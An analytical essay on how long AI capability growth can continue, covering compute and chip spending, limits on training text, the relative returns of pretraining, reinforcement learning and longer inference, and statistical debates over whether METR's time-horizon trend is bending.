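| $300 billion | Build a new advanced fab | 4–5 years |

Investors don't know whether a thousand times more compute would pay for itself, so Epoch AI expects them to scale up in steps, putting in perhaps ten times more and waiting to see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next step. The waits get longer as the steps get bigger. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and its spending was growing about 2.2 times a year. If this continued, it would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035.

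The article's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds around a year to the wait, although a later passage implies eight months. Going from $15 billion to a trillion is slightly less than two tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would give a delay of under two years. The delay reaches five years because the longer waits accumulate along the way, so the result is sensitive to how often investors stop to look.

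Some companies investing in AI don't seem to be stopping. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion when it went public, though reports of the total differ. That is about 11 times its October run rate, and Anthropic committed to it before anyone could know what the capacity would earn. Epoch AI also mentions xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build when one to two years is normal. But Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The argument's claim about physical limits is holding up better than its claim about cautious investors.

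Epoch AI's forecast covers all the compute a company owns. Companies could make training runs grow faster by giving training a larger share of that total, but this is another one-time gain. Epoch AI estimates that training runs could then grow about fivefold a year for another year or two.

### Text and its substitutes

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To estimate how many a model needs, Nesov starts with the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute. An influential 2022 estimate was about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later measured about 40 for a larger model. But most frontier models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. This saves computation but raises the best ratio. A model that uses one eighth of its parameters for each token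 needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. One that uses a thirty-second needs about six times as many, or about 240 tokens per active parameter if the ordinary ratio is 40.

By a common approximation, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If C is the total number of operations and r the best ratio, the number of tokens is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{r\,C}{6}}$$

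This gives 400 trillion tokens for the 2026 run of 4 × 10^27 operations, with r = 240. A run of about 5 × 10^28 operations on the $140 billion system of 2028 would need 1,400 trillion tokens.

On Nesov's assumptions, the best sparse model of 2026 would need more text than the roughly 240 trillion tokens that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held before 2023. That total includes junk that companies would normally filter out. Alibaba and Meta disclosed training sets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens for their Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout models in 2025.

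Companies can make up part of the shortfall by training on the same text repeatedly, until they reach the data wall at about 16 passes. In experiments that Nesov cites, up to about five passes worked nearly as well as new text. Forty trillion tokens used five times make 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 model needs. For 2028, a company would have to find 100 trillion tokens and use them 14 times, which he thinks might work, though probably not very well. A less sparse model would need less text but more compute for the same quality.

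A commenter objected that the experiments used data sets of under a trillion tokens. A collection 40 times larger may already contain the same facts in dozens of different wordings, so repeating it might stop helping much sooner. Nobody in the discussion could cite a test of this. But when researchers discarded the worse half of a data set and used the better half twice, the model improved, which suggests that careful selection gets more out of limited data.

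80,000 Hours is more optimistic because models can now produce their own training material. A company has a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keeps the correct solutions, and trains the next model on them. These solutions contain complete chains of reasoning, which web pages rarely do. According to 80,000 Hours, this largely solves the data bottleneck. The method works best where software can check the answers, and the training signal is weaker for writing or business strategy.

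Nesov had a deeper doubt in 2025, because some experiments suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally if allowed many attempts. If so, the new data would contain little that the original model couldn't have produced. One reply was that even this could be enough. If training makes a model succeed on its first attempt as often as it previously did within a hundred, its solutions can be used to pretrain a new model that starts at this higher level and should do better still with a hundred attempts. Companies could repeat the cycle for as long as each round adds something, which seems most plausible in mathematics and programming. AI's progress in mathematics since then makes the most pessimistic reading hard to maintain, although pretraining also improved over the same period and may explain some of that progress.

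In 2024, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so companies could scale it up far faster than their total supply of chips grew. According to 80,000 Hours, it now uses more than half. From now on, it can therefore grow only about as fast as total training compute.

### Researchers and better algorithms

Algorithmic progress would ease all of these limits if it continued while compute growth slowed. At the threefold yearly gain that Todd and Aschenbrenner both assume, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released two years after GPT-4, offers a rough check. Its final training run cost about $6 million, against perhaps $40 million for GPT-4. That is a 2.6-fold fall in cost per year, some of it due to cheaper chips. DeepSeek-V3 was also clearly the better model, so the figure at equal quality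 would be higher.

Keeping up this pace requires more and more people, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. 80,000 Hours expects that if the relevant workforce has to double every one to three years, the supply of talent will become a constraint in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. There are signs that AI is starting to do so. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, employees reported a 1.25-times speedup in coding and, seven months later, a 4-times speedup. But coding is only part of research, and employees are not very reliable judges of their own productivity.

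Algorithmic progress also depends on the inputs it is supposed to replace. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if the supply of chips grows more slowly, so does the number of experiments they can run. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both hiring and compute, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. By the same reasoning, a sharp slowdown in compute growth around 2029 wouldn't become obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

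How much an algorithmic improvement helps can also depend on the supply of text. Sparse models count as a large improvement because they reach the same quality with less compute, but they need three to six times as much text per active parameter. A laboratory that measures the saving while text is plentiful will overestimate how much the method helps once text is scarce. Algorithms may therefore not keep improving threefold a year if other inputs run short.

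### How many orders of magnitude remain

The table below adds up the inputs from 2026 onward. In every case, training compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 until the fast growth ends. Compute then grows at one of the slower rates above, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The end dates and the proportional slowing are assumptions. The table leaves out deliberate pauses in training and any acceleration from AI that does research. Gains are in orders of magnitude, and some sums differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

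| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth ends | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Cost of the largest training system that year | $140 billion | $330 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Yearly growth in compute afterwards | 1.4-fold | 1.55-fold | 1.55-fold |
| Training compute gained by the end date | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency gained by the end date | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Effective compute gained by the end date | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
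| Further effective compute gained by 2035 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Total gain in effective compute by 2035 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The middle column seems the most reasonable starting point. Given spending in 2026, the low case looks a little too pessimistic, while the high case requires a $1.8 trillion training system and a chip industry that has already begun to expand for it. In the middle case, effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year until 2029 and about a third as fast afterwards. Gains that took two years before the slowdown would take nearly six after it, which fits the five to seven years that 80,000 Hours suggests.

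There will not be enough text for even the middle case. If a company used all the compute of its 2029 system to pretrain a very sparse model, it would need about 2,700 trillion tokens by Nesov's formula, more than ten times as many as Common Crawl contains. Most of that compute will have to go into reinforcement learning, video or model-generated data, so three more orders of magnitude of compute may not improve models as much as the last three did.

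## Measuring what each further input buys

How much AI models improve will depend on whether companies use their compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or inference scaling. These methods improve results at very different rates per unit of compute, and public evidence on those rates is scarcest for the leading models.

### Pretraining after GPT-4.5

People who think pretraining has stalled still cite GPT-4.5 as their main evidence, and readers argued about it in the comments under Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). One commenter pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Ord replied that he had expected more than progress through about half of one benchmark, since GPT-4 had been such a large improvement that researchers needed entirely new tests for it. He also asked why OpenAI hadn't turned its most expensive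 model into a reasoning model if it thought the model was good.

Nesov's explanation, relayed by another reader, is partly about hardware. Until 2025, the best widely available servers had 1.5 terabytes of fast memory each, which made it impractical to run a model as large as GPT-4.5 through long chains of reasoning. The racks that replaced them have 13.7 terabytes. Nesov also thought people were comparing GPT-4.5 with recent models that may already have had about a third of its compute. If so, its lukewarm reception is evidence about a threefold increase in compute, and only weak evidence about a tenfold one.

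*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust a verdict based on a model without reasoning training. The researchers trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to play chess using the same stages that companies use for chatbots. The models learned first from records of human games, then from worked examples, and finally through RL on puzzles with a single best move. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. They also improved faster, with each tenfold increase in RL compute adding more points if the model had seen more games beforehand. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

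So pretraining can improve a model both directly and by making later RL more productive, and a test of GPT-4.5 without RL could only have measured the direct benefit. The chess models also show that direct benefit shrinking. As the total budget for the 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to devote to RL rose from 5 to 32 percent. These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

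Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in the spring of 2026, is the best candidate for a large pretraining gain since GPT-4.5. Its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The title of the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is its estimate of the jump. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

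Observers commonly attribute the jump to a larger pretraining run, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company had used about 10^27 operations. Leaked information suggested a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, by a reader of the system card, adds that the model invents facts less often and does much better on tests of memorised knowledge, as one would expect from a bigger base model.

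A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's finding that its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the older trend. It scored about one point above a line that rises 13.6 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI. If the jump had come from a better RL recipe, Anthropic could presumably have used that recipe for Opus 4.7 too, so the ordinary score suggests that the cause was specific to the larger model. But the commenter added that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's outputs, in which case Mythos kept the Opus line on trend.

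The compute figure complicates the attribution. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 10^27 operations is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would predict, and only about three times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5. An increase in line with the trend doesn't explain such an extraordinary rise in scores. Anthropic may have been below the compute trend and caught up, it may have found a better way to pretrain, or some of the gain may have come from RL after all. Mythos makes it hard to argue that making models bigger has stopped helping, but without a reliable compute figure for Opus 4.6, outsiders can't work out how much each tenfold increase in compute improved scores.

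### Ord's exchange rates

Ord estimated the rate for RL from OpenAI's charts for o1, which plot the model's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, against RL compute and against the amount of thinking. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the logarithmic axes, but Ord could see that each covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude. He checked his reading against a graph from the launch of o3, o1's successor, which shows o1's RL training over three orders of magnitude and o3's over one more.

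| Input | Increase shown | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL training, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | about 17 |
| RL training, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | about 16 |

The line for RL compute is about half as steep as the line for inference compute, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord concluded that climbing from 20 to 80 percent takes either 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. A straight line would put the RL figure at about 4,300, but he presumes that the points come from the middle of an S-shaped curve, and fitting one gives almost exactly 10,000. Half of that climb takes either 10 times the inference compute or 100 times the RL compute.

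To bring in pretraining, he treated each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one of them by Epoch AI, had found that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute to match such a step. Doubling the orders of magnitude again gives the RL equivalent:

$$10^2 \text{ (pretraining)} \;\approx\; 10^3 \text{ (inference)} \;\approx\; 10^{2\times 3} = 10^6 \text{ (RL)}$$

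The way RL works makes a large gap plausible, even if a millionfold increase is startling. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first, because companies used so little of it that large increases barely raised total training compute. If RL compute equals 1 percent of pretraining compute, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord calculated that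 to get one more GPT-sized step from RL, xAI would have to replace every chip in its data centre with five new data centres and run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

In the middle case for inputs, training compute grows about 50-fold by 2029. At these rates, a 50-fold increase in RL would have only the same effect as about seven times as much thinking, or a little under four times as much pretraining. Ord therefore expects less progress from compute than most forecasters do, and expects more of it to come from longer thinking.

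### How far the estimate can be trusted

The conclusion rests on very few graphs, and two of the most important have no numbers on their axes. One commenter thought the Grok 4 chart showed only that xAI had used more RL than last time. The slopes come from one company's models and versions of one mathematics exam. Ord found some support on two other benchmarks, where o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That fits his rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

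Another commenter objected in February 2026 that public comparisons between models mix up several causes. A new release may have a different base model and a different training recipe, and the company may have tested it under different conditions. Separating these causes would take experiments with fixed budgets over several generations of models.

Small errors in the slopes also matter a great deal, because they end up in an exponent. If RL takes 1.8 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, which is what a straight-line reading of the o1 graphs gives, the million drops to about 285,000. That is still far out of reach, so Ord's practical conclusion holds even with fairly large errors in reading the charts.

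It is more vulnerable to the possibility that the exchange rate changes. His data cover the years when RL was growing from almost nothing, and part of its early benefit was a one-time gain from models learning to use long chains of reasoning. Later increases might therefore help less than his line implies. On the other hand, Shen and colleagues found that returns to RL rise with the amount of pretraining, so the same RL run might help a stronger base model more. Either way, a slope from 2024 is an unreliable guide to how much RL will help a 2029 model.

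### Curves with a ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic scale never flattens, however slowly it climbs. RL might do worse than that and stop improving a model altogether. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for such a limit with more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Their largest run used 100,000 of those hours. They described each run with the formula

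$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe. At that value, the model makes 90 percent of the possible gain with three times C_mid and 99 percent with ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute adds less than 1 percent of the possible gain.

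Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula's curve to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed the prediction closely. In that run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and scored it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection.

These ceilings apply to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, and they can be raised. Before the team settled on its final recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer chains of reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other adjustments changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling. A company that hits such a limit can therefore often get past it by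 pretraining a bigger model or fixing its methods, although training longer with the same setup won't help.

It is also hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 12 to 14 billion parameters and fitted two of the runs with both the S-shaped formula and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the team continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Shen and colleagues used straight lines for their RL runs because they think researchers can't reliably identify a ceiling until a run has almost reached it.

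A smooth RL curve today is therefore compatible with both a long runway and a short one. Ord's straight-line rates could also overestimate progress from any single recipe while underestimating progress in a field that keeps changing recipes.

### New abilities or better odds

If larger base models raise the ceiling, RL may not be an independent driver at all. It may only bring out what pretraining has already put into the model, which was Nesov's doubt about model-generated training data. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the best-known experiment in favour of this view. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, but gave each model many attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is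 the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 72 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Large values of k, the number of attempts allowed, therefore reveal abilities that a model has but rarely shows.

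With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models easily outperformed the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues took a set of school-level word problems and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones solved. They found at least one attempt with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved and 23 of the 25 the RL-trained model had solved. They concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve.

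The main experiment on the other side is by Yuan and colleagues (2025). According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), they first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). If g doubled every letter of a word and f reversed the word, for example, the models would have practised both operations but never one after the other. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and they carried this skill over to new settings. Because the researchers controlled what the models had seen, they could be much more confident than Yue and colleagues about what was new, but this control required artificial tasks.

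Part of the disagreement concerns what should count as a solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces pass@k with a measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that RL does improve reasoning by this measure. The hand-checked problems in the earlier study weaken this reply a little, since the base model's reasoning on them was usually sound, but the sample was small.

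Work from 2026 mostly suggests that the answer depends on the model and the task. Cheng and colleagues found the narrowing pattern on most of their mathematics tests. But on a planning puzzle that the base model almost never solved, RL raised success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. They also sorted the models' solutions by strategy. After RL, one model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2, yet 12.7 percent of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked a strategy, and the team proved that RL could produce both effects just by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has.

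Shen and colleagues could examine the chess models more closely because they could see the probability of every move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could also raise the probability of correct moves that had started with almost none, although it reinforced some wrong moves too.

Qu explains why these results can all be true. RL can only reward what a model produces during training. If a model can perform every step of a solution but never combines them, it gets no reward and learns nothing. In experiments on three small models, some could perform every step reliably but still did not improve with RL. After a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps, RL produced substantial gains.

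Whether a one-in-a-billion solution was "already in" the base model matters little to a forecaster, since nobody could have found it by sampling a billion times. RL's dependence on the base model matters more. RL seems to help most where pretraining or worked examples have made success at least occasional, so it can improve models faster than pretraining does for a while, but probably not indefinitely. In that case, forecasters who add the gains from pretraining and RL as if they were independent will overestimate the runway if pretraining slows and underestimate it if pretraining speeds up again.

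### What longer thinking costs

Inference scaling looks much better than RL scaling at Ord's rates. A 100-fold increase in thinking raised o1's score on AIME from 20 to 80 percent, and he found similar gains for Anthropic's first reasoning model and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Some other models levelled off below 80 percent or improved more slowly on certain benchmarks.

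A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, whereas longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. If an attempt costs $1 at 20 percent accuracy and $100 at 80 percent, the average cost of a correct answer rises 25-fold, from $5 to $125. Longer thinking also takes up chips, so a company with a fixed supply that makes every answer ten times longer can serve only a tenth as many requests.

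In posts from October 2025, Ord estimated how much of the improvement from base models to reasoning models came from RL training and how much came from longer answers. He credited RL with the gain that remained when both models wrote answers of the same length, and longer answers with the rest. Longer answers accounted for 82, 63 and 92 percent of the gain on three benchmarks. The split is somewhat arbitrary because, as Ord acknowledges, base models can't make good use of such long chains of reasoning until RL teaches them to. One could reasonably give RL some of the credit for the gain from longer answers too.

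Going by these figures, much of AI companies' progress has come from spending more to run their models. One commenter asked whether a translation agency would pay four times as much to halve the errors in its translations if it still needed a person to correct the rest. A customer like that would stop paying for longer thinking well before the technology reached its limit.

The same evidence also supports a more optimistic reading. According to Ord, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. At a constant price per token, two generations cut the cost of a given result about ninefold, and a little over four generations at that rate would offset a 100-fold cost increase. The February 2026 commenter pointed out that companies can train the next model on the checked answers that long thinking produces, so money spent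 on inference also improves later models instead of being a permanent added cost.

The cost of the best available result can rise while the cost of any particular result falls, so people who cite one trend against the other are often discussing different quantities. Ord's evidence is in tokens, but a customer's bill also depends on the price per token, which tends to be higher for larger models. The runway argument depends on how that bill compares with a worker's wage. Longer thinking can keep funding the next round of training as long as a finished task costs less than paying a person to do it. For a task that now costs $50, a tenfold increase is affordable if the task is worth $10,000 but not if it is worth $60.

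### Work without an answer key

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where software can check the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the standard form of RL as "fundamentally constrained" to such tasks and proposes training models on demonstrations instead. The constraint would hardly matter if the skills learned on these tasks carried over to all others.

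Cheng and colleagues tested how well gains from training carry over between subjects. They trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming but not better in general. Predictions of further gains were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Their models' scores on AIME rose along with their scores on the practice problems. But AIME is also a mathematics test, and in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stagnated while scores on problems like those in training kept rising.

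None of these experiments measured whether models improved at work that has no answer key. The tests of transfer mostly had correct answers, so they show how far skills transfer from one checkable subject to another. Transfer between mathematics and programming was patchy, which is a bad sign for tasks like writing a persuasive report or choosing a research question, since these are probably further from the training problems than programming is from mathematics. But the small models in these studies may transfer less than the leading ones do, and companies can have people or other models grade work that software can't check, though such grades are noisier and easier to game than a check against a mathematical answer.

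Pretraining doesn't have this limitation, since it covers nearly every subject that people write about. Ord has called it AI's greatest boost to generality. If pretraining slows and RL takes over, progress could become more uneven, fast where answers are checkable and slow elsewhere. AI research includes both kinds of work: software can measure whether a change makes a training run faster, but not whether a line of research is worth two years of effort. METR's time horizon relies on automatically scored tasks and the ECI draws mostly on tests with known answers, so a slowdown in work that is harder to check could begin well before either measure showed it.

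## Testing the trend for a bend

Even on work that software can score, a slowdown takes time to show in the time horizon or the ECI. Growth that is about to level off looks almost the same as growth that will continue for years, so forecasters with the same few data points can disagree about whether the trend has begun to bend.

### How far an S-curve falls behind

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve. Here h is the time horizon, K is the ceiling it eventually approaches, r is its early growth rate, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow:

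$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. The curve is then nearly identical to a pure exponential:

$$E(t) = K e^{\,r(t-t_0)}$$

Dividing one by the other gives the gap between them at any date:

$$\frac{h}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{h}{K}$$

So the logistic curve falls short of its own exponential by the fraction h/K, the share of the ceiling it has reached. At the inflection point it has reached half the ceiling, which puts it at half the exponential's value, or exactly one doubling behind. If the horizon doubles every four months in the early phase, the gap develops like this:

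| Time from the inflection point | Share of the ceiling reached | Doublings behind the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months before | 10% | 0.15 |
| 6 months before | 25% | 0.4 |
| At the inflection point | 50% | 1 |
| 6 months after | 75% | 2 |
| 13 months after | 90% | 3.3 |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to show the early part of this gap. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 117 to 480. If GPT-5 had been exactly at the inflection point of an S-curve, the matching exponential would have predicted 428 minutes, which is inside the interval. Half a year later, the gap would have been two doublings, which would have been much easier to detect.

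This comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty. The interval describes how much the estimate could change with an entirely new set of tasks. Since all the models attempt much the same tasks, the difference between two models is more certain than either score. But forecasters have to estimate the original exponential from the same data, so if the last few points have started to bend, they pull the fitted line down and make the gap look smaller than it is.

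METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group tracks its results, gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### The bend of June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to METR's results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid put the inflection point far in the future, but they found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their sigmoid also fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

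Much of this difference arises because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. A 20-minute miss on a model with a three-hour horizon adds 400 to the squared error, while predicting 10 minutes for a model with a 5-minute horizon adds only 25, even though that prediction is off by a factor of two. The sigmoid therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR's exponential fit weights every factor-of-two error equally, so it does worse on a test that measures error in minutes. The sigmoid, a logistic curve, also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both were fitted on the same terms, the logistic could never do worse on the data used to fit it.

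The errors are also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The square roots of 27 and 340 give typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes. Even if the exponential's entire error came from one model, that miss would be 71 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the set, ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of that growth are. This more modest claim follows from the logistic formula alone, but the date of June 2025 needs much better evidence than they had.

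### Two drivers and a theorem

They had a second argument, which is more interesting for the runway debate because it gives a reason for a bend. They suggest that the underlying language models improved exponentially until scaling them became too expensive, and that reasoning then took over. Their two-part model multiplies the contributions:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

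Here d is a model's release date, b is the capability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. Both b and r follow S-curves, and the two γ terms set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

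The second date was a forecast, since the data ended in November 2025. It also rested on little evidence, because only about seven of the 15 models were reasoning models and the reasoning part of the formula has three adjustable numbers.

A separate way to check the claim that base models had peaked is to have models answer without writing out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this on 43 benchmarks. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 were right about half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The usual horizon, measured with reasoning, doubles about three times as fast. That fits the idea that reasoning produced most of the recent speed. The yearly doubling without reasoning fits less well with a plateau in base models,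 although an average over seven years could hide a recent slowdown, and reasoning training may also improve the answers a model gives without reasoning.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply one another. They take k components, each following an S-curve, with inflection points spaced evenly in time at intervals of α:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

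They show that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing between the first and the last, and then levels off. After the last one, it is always at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most two doublings remain. The growth rate of the product makes the reason easier to see:

$$\frac{d \ln f}{dx} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(1 - \sigma(x - i\alpha)\big)$$

Each component adds nearly 1 to the growth rate well before its inflection point, one half at that point, and almost nothing long afterwards. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have not yet reached their inflection points. If three such components produce a doubling every four months, two will produce a doubling every six months, and one will take a year. To keep the original pace, researchers have to find a new component each time an old one levels off.

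With a fixed set of components, the growth rate can only fall. METR's trend has sped up, so the theorem can't describe its whole history unless a new component was added to the product. Reasoning is the obvious candidate, and the two-part model allows for it by adding its second component when reasoning models appear. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether another will follow.

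### What the next models scored

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old task suite, the best models around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes (94 for o3 in April and 109 for Grok 4 in July), so the single sigmoid implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues' preprint doesn't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its results in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The model scored 289 minutes on the old suite, the same one Ge and colleagues had used. This score is the cleanest test of the sigmoid, but its interval was very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true value could still have been below 200.

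Later scores are harder to compare because METR changed its measurements twice. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214, and cut an early GPT-4's by 35 percent. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. After both changes, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by 55 percent, as for GPT-5, gives about 310 minutes (5.2 hours), less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so even the lower end is just above the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

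Together these results rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among wrongly predicted bends, followed by two from other fields. But the long-run exponential was also too low. Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her own median forecast in January was 24 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

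The two-part model is harder to judge. Like METR's seven-month doubling, it predicted too little progress for early 2026, but its distinctive prediction is for the period after July. By then the best models had passed the range that METR can measure reliably.

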